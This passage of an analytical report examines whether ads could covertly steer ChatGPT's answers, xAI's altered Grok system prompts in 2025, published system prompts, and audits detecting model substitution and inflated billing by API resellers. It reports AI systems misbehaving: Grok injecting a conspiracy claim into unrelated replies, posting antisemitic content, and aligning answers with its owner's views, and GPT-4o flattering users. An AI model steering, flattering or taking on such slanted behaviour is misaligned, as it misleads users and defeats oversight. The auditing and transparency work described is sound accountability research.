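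Training could break the promise even with no ad data present. After a model has learned to write, developers improve it by rewarding some answers over others. If the reward included clicks on ads, or something correlated with clicks, the model would gradually learn to write answers that lead to them. Even without favouring a particular brand, it could turn more conversations toward things people can buy, or end its advice at the moment when an ad would be welcome. Even if the reward did not include revenue, training several versions of a model and releasing the one that earned OpenAI the most in trials would have much the same effect.

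*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that ordinary users cannot inspect the training data or the fine-tuning and so cannot tell whether someone has tilted the answers. The relevant evidence is a record of which signals went into the training reward, where the data came from, and which measurements decided a release. OpenAI has said that it optimises answers for helpfulness and does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. An auditor with these records could check both statements. Without them, comparing the answers given to paying and free users would not help much, because the same tilted model might serve both.

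Product decisions can also favour partners. A product team chooses which shops ChatGPT searches, whose prices it uses and which company's booking button it shows. These choices could tilt answers toward companies that pay OpenAI, even if the ad system were kept separate from the answers and the model's training favoured no one. The tilt may even be accidental. Advertisers can now supply product feeds, which are files that list a shop's goods and prices. OpenAI has not said that its shopping answers use these feeds. If they did, advertisers would do better than their rivals simply because ChatGPT had fresher data about their products.

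The natural way to test this promise is to compare answers with an ad campaign on and off, which has become much easier since OpenAI opened advertising to small buyers. Researchers could buy ads for a few modest brands on randomly chosen days, ask the same shopping questions every day from fresh accounts, and count how often the answers name each brand. Choosing the days at random would separate the campaign's effect from that of OpenAI's frequent updates, which Seer Interactive's before-and-after comparison could not do. The test would need a great many questions because ChatGPT's answers vary so much between attempts.

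A clean result would be weak evidence about a large partner with its own contract, since nobody would change the answers for a campaign worth a few hundred dollars. Big advertisers could randomise their own campaigns, or a regulator could require OpenAI to randomise them. The comparison would also miss any preference that remains when the ads stop, including one the model learned in training. To check a standing partnership, auditors would have to read the contract and the history of changes to the ranking.

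### OpenAI's case and its critics

OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access. This is a serious argument because, by OpenAI's count, more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and most of them would presumably lose something if the company withdrew the free tier or cut it back. OpenAI also argues that it has an interest in being honest, since people use ChatGPT because they trust it and the company has subscriptions to protect.

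As evidence, OpenAI reported in March that the pilot had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. This shows that users did not mind the ads, but it cannot show that the answers were independent, because users who do not notice steering keep trusting the assistant. Most of the bookshop's customers noticed nothing. The same problem weakens the argument from self-interest, since fear of losing trust restrains a company only to the extent that somebody could discover the steering.

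In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the AI industry is copying social media by turning consumers' attention into money, and that OpenAI's search feature and web browser set off a race for data on what people do online. The changes since February fit the history of social media fairly well. In about six months, OpenAI added bidding, purchase tracking and custom audiences, which are all standard in social-media advertising. These tools all concern the choice of ads, however, and while the essay gives reason to watch for influence on answers, it offers no evidence of it so far.

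In *Advertising Will Change AI*, an article for a Canadian internet-policy clinic, David Fewer argues that advertising gives the developer a second customer with more money than the user, and that the developer ends up shaping its audience to suit advertisers. This is the best argument for taking seriously the risk that ads influence answers through training, because a gradual change of priorities would affect training without anyone deciding to break a promise.

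The NYU Stern Center adds that advertisers are unlikely to be satisfied with a labelled box when the attraction of ChatGPT is the conversation itself. So far they seem satisfied, spending on labelled boxes at a rate of $1 billion a year. But OpenAI says it will look for "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users, which is the direction the critics predicted.

Other companies have made different choices about ads. Google puts them in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, by default for all users. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Anthropic says that its assistant Claude will stay free of ads and that advertisers will not influence its responses. A company without advertisers has less reason to break such a promise, but outsiders cannot inspect its training either.

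### What American law can do about a broken promise

Existing US law makes OpenAI answerable for its promise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The commission does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

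If payment influenced ChatGPT's recommendations, OpenAI could face two kinds of deception case, one for not disclosing the influence and one for falsely stating that ads do not influence answers. The commission presumes that express claims such as OpenAI's matter to consumers, so the promise makes OpenAI easier to pursue than a company that made none.

In a 2020 case, the commission alleged that LendEDU, a website comparing student loans and other financial products, told consumers its information was objective while selling higher positions in its rankings. The company settled for $350,000. The legal theory would be almost the same if a company sold influence over a paragraph of advice instead of a ranking, though slanted wording is harder to prove than a paid position.

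The commission's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, cover recommendations that seem to come from someone other than the advertiser. An advertisement must clearly disclose any connection between the endorser and the seller that the audience would not expect and that would affect how much weight people give the recommendation. A paid recommendation in ChatGPT's own voice would arguably fall under the guides, since users would take it for the assistant's independent view. However, the commission wrote the guides with people and organisations in mind, and they are not binding, so it would still have to prove a violation of Section 5.

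The FTC's remedies are also limited. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court closed its main route to recovering consumers' money, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. It can usually get an order, with penalties if the company breaks it. An order can require regular outside assessments, but their value depends on what the assessor is told to examine. Facebook was under such an order when an assessor's 2017 report found its privacy controls effective, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on tens of millions of users. An order on answer independence would therefore have to specify what the assessor must inspect, including the model's inputs and the training rewards.

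State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation, and they can usually demand internal documents before they sue. To test answer independence, the attorneys general who began an inquiry in June 2026 would need more than screenshots of labelled ads. They would have to ask for the list of systems that can write to the model's input, the measurements used to decide each release, and any contract that gives a partner a place in the answers.

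## Grok's changed instructions: publishing and controlling system prompts

For several hours on May 14, 2025, the chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about a supposed genocide of white people in South Africa. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, blamed a change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on. The company has since renamed itself, as SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) show.

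### The replies about South Africa

On May 13 Musk shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road. The person who posted it claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. X users often ask Grok to check such claims, and this time it answered that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

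By xAI's later account, somebody changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time. During the day, X users began posting screenshots of strange replies. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the *New York Times*, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). People had asked about a picture of a dog, a baseball player's salary or HBO's name changes, and Grok brought up South Africa. When they objected, it apologised and then brought it up again. CNBC put its own questions to Grok and got similar replies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, so the screenshots were not fakes.

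The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on May 15 it posted an explanation, which VentureBeat printed in full. The company said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", and that whoever made it had got around the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or publish the text of the modification.

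Grok's replies are undisputed, but the explanation for them depends on xAI's word. The change was plausibly in the system prompt. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to alter a chatbot's output very fast, with no regard for side effects, would edit the prompt. Others suspected a tool that feeds text to the model. It is harder to say whether the change was unauthorized. Gizmodo points to Musk's post from the day before, but acknowledges that it has no proof he was involved and that employees may have acted to please him.

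Grok's own account of its instructions is very weak evidence, because a language model can easily compose an instruction that fits what people are already saying about it. Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci the text of a supposed instruction to treat the genocide claim as real and to reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated", which would explain its replies. But when CNBC asked Grok whether its makers had programmed it to promote the claim, it answered no.

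### The changes of February and July 2025

In February xAI had blamed an employee for a similar change. Users found that the system prompt kept Grok from naming Musk or President Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. At the time, Grok showed its prompt to people who asked, which is probably how users found the instruction.

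The July incident was worse. Around July 6, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Users noticed and accused the company of tilting Grok to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). On July 8, Grok began posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

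xAI's explanation appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other software in the chain brought back a set of discarded instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI says it identified these lines by experiment. With them in place, Grok took its tone from the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

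This explanation may understate the model's role. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small change of prompt does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. If Bicking is right, xAI's training had left Grok unusually susceptible to such changes.

Later controversies had other causes, or causes that outsiders cannot establish. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, recalls when Grok rated Musk as smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Grok's prompt, its training or the posts it retrieves could each have produced this praise. In August 2026 users exploited a loophole to make Grok post offensive messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). Grok called it a "prompt-injection glitch", but this is again the chatbot's own account. Two state attorneys general brought the suits described in Scripps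 News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), which concern a product feature rather than a hidden instruction.

### Whether xAI's remedies worked

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can see every past version of a file. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

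The first published files held mostly technical instructions and no political steering, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, as one would expect after xAI had reversed the change. Publication also made a new kind of outside test possible. The *New York Times* took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the prompts xAI had used at different dates. In one example from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to answer under the May 16 prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt.

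By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to the *Times* passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Those counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because if 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Answers that reversed after a particular edit are stronger evidence, as is a comparison with the business version of Grok, which ran without these instructions and answered the same questions much more neutrally.

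The published prompts did not always match the live service. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about not being afraid to offend had never appeared in the published history, although xAI blamed it for the July posts. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Replays like the *Times*'s are incomplete if the prompts they start from are incomplete.

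xAI also seems to have let the files go stale. In a copy of xAI's GitHub page from the autumn of 2025, the prompts had last changed on September 2. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a tracking page from about May 2026, puts the latest change six months earlier. This is thin evidence, and a company may leave a prompt alone for half a year. But xAI had made at least three deliberate changes in July 2025 alone. In April 2026 Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, which suggests that Willison no longer counted xAI.

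xAI's promise of review was weaker than it sounded, because the company already had a review process in May and somebody got around it. In July, the harmful instructions came in through an update to other software, so a reviewer who read only proposed edits to the prompt would have missed them.

xAI says its monitoring team saw the bad replies on the morning of July 8. The shutdown came at 3 p.m., sixteen hours after 11 p.m. the night before, so the team had seen the replies at least three hours earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes the company's first public reaction, in which it thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify problems quickly. xAI still responded faster than in May, when it took more than a day to say anything.

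### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts before xAI did, and without a scandal prompting it. It released the Claude 3 system prompt once, in March 2024, and has regularly published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). It also promised to log changes. Willison has turned the archive into a series of dated files, so anyone can see which sentences Anthropic added or removed between two models.

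In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for almost three weeks. In a passage from August, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 instructs the model to confirm this if asked, give a fair account, and treat the controls like any other political topic. Anthropic has an interest in how its chatbot describes the company's trouble with the government, but because the instruction is public, readers can judge whether it is fair.

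Anthropic's publication has gaps too. Willison found that the published text left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, which also shape its behaviour. It also does not cover the developer interface, so it is of little use to a company that builds Claude into its own product. xAI went further on this point. The Future of Life Institute noted that in November 2025 xAI's repository included the text it inserts ahead of a business customer's own instructions.

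Other companies also insert such text. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's developer interface, using a system prompt that contained only an instruction to speak French. The model gave the correct date in French. It cannot have learned the date from its training or from Willison's prompt, so OpenAI must have supplied it in an instruction that the customer could not see. A date is harmless, but the appliance shop from the first section would have no way to read anything else OpenAI inserted with it.

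### What a published prompt leaves out

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. It wrote that May that it had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, which, together with other changes, weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The usual tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Platformer describes the update as a silent change behind the scenes.

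Publishing the system prompt would not have revealed this change, because the change was in the model. It would have shown only the first repair, when OpenAI edited the prompt to reduce the flattery while it restored the old model. The episode looks like a defect, and nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. But a provider that did want to keep people talking, or to please advertisers, could change its model in the same way and publish a prompt that showed no sign of it.

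Grok may be a smaller example. After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk, Trump and misinformation stayed milder than before, including in tests in April. The Decoder infers that xAI also used other controls, such as further training. That is possible, but a new model version or different search results could have had the same effect. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody asked xAI to be open about such controls too.

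Retrieval can also bias answers without any instruction in the system prompt. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. xAI said the model could identify its maker and searched for views to align its answers with. The company then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis". Again, the public prompt file recorded the fix but could not have revealed the problem in advance.

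Finally, the published prompt may differ from the one a particular user's model receives. Grok's published prompt is a template with conditional passages, some of which apply only if the user has search or memory switched on. A provider could add a condition for one country, or for a tenth of users, and leave it out of the public copy. To prove that a published prompt is the one in use, a provider needs special hardware, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

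The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* accepts that a patient company could hide its manipulation in training. It therefore argues that companies should also publish their behaviour specifications, the documents that set out the values and rules training should instil. Anthropic and OpenAI do this. xAI had not published a detailed specification by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). However, a specification records only what a company intends, and OpenAI's was already public when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

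### How to control a change

In May, an employee added a line about South Africa to Grok's system prompt at 3:15 in the morning. A sound change process would have stopped the edit at any of several points.

First, a second person has to approve any change to the system prompt, and the servers must be set up not to load a prompt without that approval. If approval is only a rule for staff, someone in a hurry can ignore it. The approver should see the complete text that the model will read, including anything other software adds, because that is how the July instructions got in.

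Next, the software gives the complete text a version number and stores it with every answer, along with the model version and search settings. When a user complains about a reply, staff can look up the instructions used for it and find every other answer written under them. In July, such records would have shown immediately whether the antisemitic replies had started with the new version.

Before release, the company runs a fixed set of test questions under the old prompt and the new one. For an edit like the one in May, 300 everyday questions about baseball, television and pets would be enough. If none of the answers mentions South Africa, the true rate is very probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean answers only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The May prompt would have failed this test within minutes. Detecting subtler slants requires questions on politics or competing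 products, each asked several times. The tests also have to resemble real use. Grok's July replies depended partly on the posts above them, so questions asked without those posts could have missed the fault. OpenAI also found that a test set cannot catch a fault that nobody thought to measure. Running the same questions again after release at least shows whether the live service behaves as the test version did.

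The company should release the new prompt to a small share of users first and keep the old one ready to restore. Restoring a prompt can take minutes, but restoring a model takes longer. OpenAI needed about a day to bring back the earlier GPT-4o.

Last, business customers need notice of a change, ideally in advance and with the new version number, so they can run their own test questions. For an urgent repair, notice within about a day afterwards seems reasonable. Platformer reports that Google replaced a version of its Gemini model with one that was better at writing code but that some early testers found worse at other tasks. A company using Gemini for those other tasks would want to know the date of the switch.

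This process protects a company from a careless or rebellious employee. It does much less when the owner wants the change, because the second approver works for the owner too. According to Gizmodo, Musk was so upset in 2023 that President Biden's Super Bowl post got more views than his own that he flew to Twitter's headquarters to demand changes to the ranking software. Someone outside the company has to hold a copy of the records to restrain an owner.

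### Who should be able to read the prompt

Misuse is one of two serious reasons for companies to keep a prompt or specification secret. The document may describe exactly what a model must not reveal, such as a list of the most dangerous bomb-making techniques, an example given by the AI Futures Project. The project suggests that companies black out such passages, explain why, and have outside experts confirm that nothing else is hidden there.

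For most prompts the danger is smaller, because skilled users can extract them anyway. Secrecy mainly hides them from ordinary users, who don't try to extract them. When ChatGPT gained a study mode in July 2025, Willison asked for its system prompt in several ways and got the same text each time, which is decent evidence that the text was real.

The other reason for keeping prompts secret is to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's study mode supports this argument, since it is built from instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other specialists, and a rival could copy them. For a small company with a tutoring app, the prompt may be most of the product. The argument is weaker for a large chatbot's general instructions. Anthropic has published Claude's for more than two years with no obvious harm to its business.

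Disclosing system prompts only to a regulator would satisfy both objections. Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that companies signing the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must include the system prompt in a report on each model. xAI has signed that chapter. But a report can go out of date within days when a company edits its prompt as often as xAI did in July 2025. X users also spotted the February, May and July problems faster than any regulator reading reports could have.

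Providers of large consumer chatbots should therefore publish their general prompts, with only narrow redactions that an outside auditor has checked, and should release each version automatically as it goes live. They should also give business customers any text they place ahead of the customers' own instructions. Large buyers can demand this by contract, as the United States government has begun to do. An integrator such as the appliance shop could show its full prompt only to an auditor, as Lin and colleagues propose, but it should still have to tell its customers about any line that favours its own brand, because that line is not a trade secret worth protecting.

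A company could publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project answers that companies can also lie about car emissions or the calories in a cookie, but most don't, because regulators, investors and journalists punish an explicit lie more severely than silence. It also proposes legal protection for whistleblowers, since an employee who maintains the secret prompt is best placed to reveal it. The July omission looks more like carelessness than a lie, but it lasted until xAI quoted the missing line in its apology.

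## Model substitution: checking that the named model is the one answering

Model substitution means serving a different, smaller or degraded model under the name of the one the customer chose. A provider can do this even if it publishes its system prompt accurately. The answers stay fluent, so a shop that pays for a large model and gets a small one may notice only that its assistant makes more mistakes.

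The usual motive for substitution is to save money. Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, consists of about 70 billion numbers called weights. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes of expensive memory. A host that rounds each weight to one byte, a technique called quantization, needs half as much. It can save far more by passing requests to a model a tenth of the size. A host may also divert requests to a less busy model when the requested one is overloaded, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

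Charging by the token gives the host a second incentive to cheat. Sun and colleagues explain that the host bills for the tokens it reports at the promised model's price, while its own costs depend on the tokens it actually produces and the model it actually runs. It can therefore increase its profit by overreporting tokens or running a cheaper model.

Model substitution is the undeclared change that customers can best test for themselves, because they can get the genuine model elsewhere. Anyone can download and run Llama, and developers of closed models sell access to them directly. A customer can put the same questions to the provider's service and to the genuine model, then compare the answers. With a steered shopping assistant, by contrast, nobody can see the answer it would have given unsteered.

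### The 2024 audit of Llama hosts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. In its basic form, the customer puts 25 questions to the suspect service ten times each, and does the same with a trusted copy of the model. Software then takes pairs of answers to the same question and counts the positions at which their text agrees. If one model wrote everything, a pair with one answer from each source should agree about as well as a pair from a single source. The test therefore calculates:

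distance = (average agreement within the reference) + (average agreement within the service) − 2 × (average agreement between the two)

The software can test whether a distance is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the answers between the two piles many times and counting how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, an endpoint being one model at one host. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had published for four Llama models. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed at least one test, as did three of Amazon's four. At the time only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the answers. One of them, Together AI, said that it quantized models, yet it passed every test, so a pass does not prove that a host runs the original at full precision. (Liang, a co-founder of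 Together AI, disclosed the connection.)

Some differences were as large as a change of model. For example, output from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's was. But the printed samples look more like Llama with less variety than like a different model. All three of Perplexity's continuations of a text about a book of interviews named the same publisher and year, while those from the original weights varied. A host running the genuine model could produce this by ignoring the customer's randomness setting.

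### What later audits found at resellers

Later audits looked mostly at companies that resell closed models, comparing them with the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to leading models in countries where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. The study found 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but poorly.

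LLMmap's errors cannot account for all eleven failures. The researchers tested it on six services they set up themselves, three correctly labeled and three mislabeled, and it wrongly failed the correctly labeled ones 3% of the time. At that rate, about one of 24 correctly labeled endpoints would fail.

It is less clear how many of the eleven endpoints are frauds. Six matched a clearly weaker model. One of these resellers charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini and returned answers that looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A seventh endpoint matched an older version of the right model. The remaining four matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, which is hard to explain as an attempt to save money.

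Two of the six weak matches are also hard to believe. LLMmap identified the GPT-5 endpoints at two resellers as GLM-4-9B, another small open model, but these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of the same problems. LLMmap can only return models in its database, so it may have returned the closest wrong one.

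Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten gateways, which sell many companies' models through one account. They asked 55 questions five times each and trained software to recognise each model from features such as the number of reasoning steps and whether its answers are right. The software recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers as coming from GPT-5. Of the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, five scored 89% or more on the same measure, and the others scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. The middle figures suggest that only some requests reached GPT-5, although altered settings might have a similar effect. The study disguises the gateways' names, so customers cannot use the results to avoid the worst ones.

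In July 2026, *One Token Is Enough* compared 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model on the marketplace OpenRouter. In ten of these pairs, the two hosts' answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The paper overstates this result by describing it as a bigger difference than two distinct models typically show, since the threshold is the bottom 5% of differences between models, not the middle.

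These shares are not estimates for the whole market, because the researchers chose services that were popular, reachable or suspicious. A company that buys directly from a large developer faces a smaller risk than one that buys from an anonymous reseller.

### Deliberate substitution and engineering faults

A failed test shows that two services answer differently, which can happen for many innocent reasons. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness in two open models and sent 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copies. The hosts' outputs never exactly matched those from the copies, probably because processors and software round numbers differently. The July 2026 comparison also found a marked difference between GPT-4 from Microsoft and GPT-4 from OpenAI, though Microsoft has no obvious reason to substitute another model.

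Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash service answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while all three shadow APIs scored about 37%, even though LLMmap identified the right model at each. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had disabled or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They may be right, but three separately run services are unlikely to have reached nearly the same score through independent decisions. Most of the 17 services use related open-source reselling software, so a shared default setting or supplier could be responsible.

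A gateway can also send the genuine model only part of the conversation. The gateway audit by Lin and colleagues included 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference early and changed it halfway. At the last turn, the official GPT-4o got the current preference right in all five conversations. Through one gateway, the answer was right in only two, perhaps because the gateway had dropped the earlier turns or because another model was answering.

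Given this uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues sensibly call a difference in behaviour a divergence, and speak of evidence for substitution only when the answers match a specific other model. Even their strongest term, "deceptive model claim", does not imply that the operator meant to deceive. Only the host's routing records or its suppliers' invoices could settle that.

Buyers can avoid having to prove intent if the contract names the model, its version, its numerical precision and its reasoning settings, and treats any undeclared change as a breach. Whether the host cheated or misconfigured a server, output integrity fails and the shop's customers get worse advice.

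### Other ways to test a model's identity

Asking the model for its name does not verify which model is answering. In the trials by Cai and colleagues, models named at most their family and developer, and a line in the system prompt could make them claim a different identity.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, are more useful. The customer runs one on the service and compares the result with the official score. This reveals large downgrades but usually misses quantization. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark and 77.8% after quantization to one byte per weight. The quantized copy did better on graduate-level science. But a benchmark revealed the collapse of Gemini's medical answers when LLMmap did not, so it is worth using both kinds of test.

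Some services also return the probability the model gave each token it wrote. A customer who runs a copy of the same model can compare these probabilities with the copy's. Even quantization shifts them, but they also shift a little between processors. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest test that needs only software, but they report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The test doesn't work for closed models, because customers cannot run them. In March 2025, four of eleven providers surveyed returned no probabilities.

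The cheapest test uses one-word answers. Language models asked for a random choice tend to favour particular answers, which differ from model to model. When *One Token Is Enough* asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The study put ten such requests (a colour, an animal, a coin flip and so on) in four languages to 165 models, for $34 in all. It compared pairs of answer sets using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no answer in common.

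| Test | Access needed | Cost of a check | Substitutes detected | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of text | Text; a trusted copy | Under $1 | 77% of altered copies (median) | 5%, set in advance | Gao and colleagues |
| LLMmap | Text; a database of known models | At least 24 questions | 95% | 3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Benchmark scores | Text; official scores | Often hundreds of questions | Large downgrades; no rate given | No rate given | Cai and colleagues |
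| Token probabilities | Probabilities; one's own copy | Running the copy | Quantization too; no rate given | No rate given | Cai and colleagues |
| One-word answers | Text; a trusted service | At most a few cents for 240 answers | 92.7% with 600 answers, 89.4% with 120 | 7.3% and 10.6% | *One Token Is Enough* |

These rates were measured under favourable conditions, so customers should expect worse results. Cai and colleagues tried the text-sample test on smaller quantized models and detected fewer than 20% of them. The rates for one-word answers come from comparing two halves of the same data. When the reference came from a different host, the chance that a genuine pair looked more alike than a false one fell from 97% to 88%.

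False alarms also matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hosts substitute models and a customer tests all 1,000 with the 600-answer version. The test would flag about 46 of the 50 cheats and 69 of the 950 honest hosts, so three in five flagged hosts would be honest. An alarm alone therefore justifies running a different kind of test and asking the host for an explanation, but not cancelling the contract.

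### How many answers a test needs

A simple case shows what decides the size of a test. Suppose the true model answers yes to a certain question 70% of the time and the substitute 55%. The customer collects n answers from the trusted service and n from the suspect one, then compares the two shares. Chance alone makes the difference between them vary, with a standard deviation of

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / n] = √(0.4575 / n)

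To limit false alarms to 5%, the customer raises an alarm only when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. The true difference of 0.15 must therefore equal 2.80 standard deviations, which gives

n = 2.80² × 0.4575 / 0.15² ≈ 160

In the washing-machine example, where the shares were 30% and 45%, the customer needs about 160 answers from each service.

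Now suppose the host diverts only a tenth of requests to the substitute. The suspect service then says yes 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 55% = 68.5% of the time, and the difference shrinks to 0.015:

n = 2.80² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.685 × 0.315) / 0.015² ≈ 15,000

The difference is ten times smaller, so the customer needs almost a hundred times as many answers, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect with the text-sample test. When a quantized copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest host.

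One-word answers in the July 2026 study cost about a hundredth of a cent each, so 30,000 would cost roughly $3. If the host diverts only one request in a hundred, the customer needs about 1.5 million answers from each service, which would cost about $300 in total. The bigger obstacle is that a test this sensitive would also detect small innocent differences between hosts, and the customer could not tell those from the effect of diverted requests.

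### Inflated bills and padded answers

Customers can check an invoice more easily than they can check which model answered. They multiply the numbers of new input tokens, cached input tokens (text the service has recently processed, often cheaper) and output tokens by their published prices, then add the results. Lin and colleagues did this for GPT-4o at the ten gateways. Eight charged the amount implied by their own prices and token counts, one charged 7.6% too much and one charged 62.8% too much.

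This check assumes the reported token counts are correct. One of the eight gateways whose bills were correct reported 365,000 output tokens, while OpenAI's own service used 201,000 for the same questions. The gateway may have run a wordier model, lengthened the answers or miscounted.

Providers can miscount tokens because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can report a longer split and overcharge significantly without raising suspicion. It proposes charging by the character, so that providers gain nothing from the choice of split. But they would still earn more from a longer answer.

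*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the remaining problem, in which the model and the token count are genuine but the provider has secretly made the answers longer. In the paper's experiments, padding made answers at least ten times as long on average and barely changed their accuracy. Customers cannot detect padding from length alone unless they know how long the answer should have been.

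An audit published in September 2026 uses the fact that a padded answer is hard to lengthen. The customer asks 20 questions twice, once normally and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. A normal service gives a much longer answer the second time. A question scores one point if the answer grows by 60% or less and two if it does not grow at all. The service fails if its three highest scores add up to at least three. The audit needs 40 calls and no trusted reference, so it is easier to run than most tests of a model's identity.

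On four open models, the audit detected padding 85.1% of the time, averaged over services that padded from none to all of their answers. With 50 questions, the detection rate rose to 94.4%. False alarms averaged below 2% but reached 7.3% for one model with an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt.

When Chen and colleagues audited 15 commercial services, seven failed. They stress that this does not prove intent, and the pattern of failures is another reason for caution. All four services selling the old GPT-4o mini passed, while seven of the ten selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models failed. Newer models may reason step by step without being asked, so the extra request would add little even at an honest service. The published results don't include a run on OpenAI's own service, which would have shown whether the genuine models also fail.

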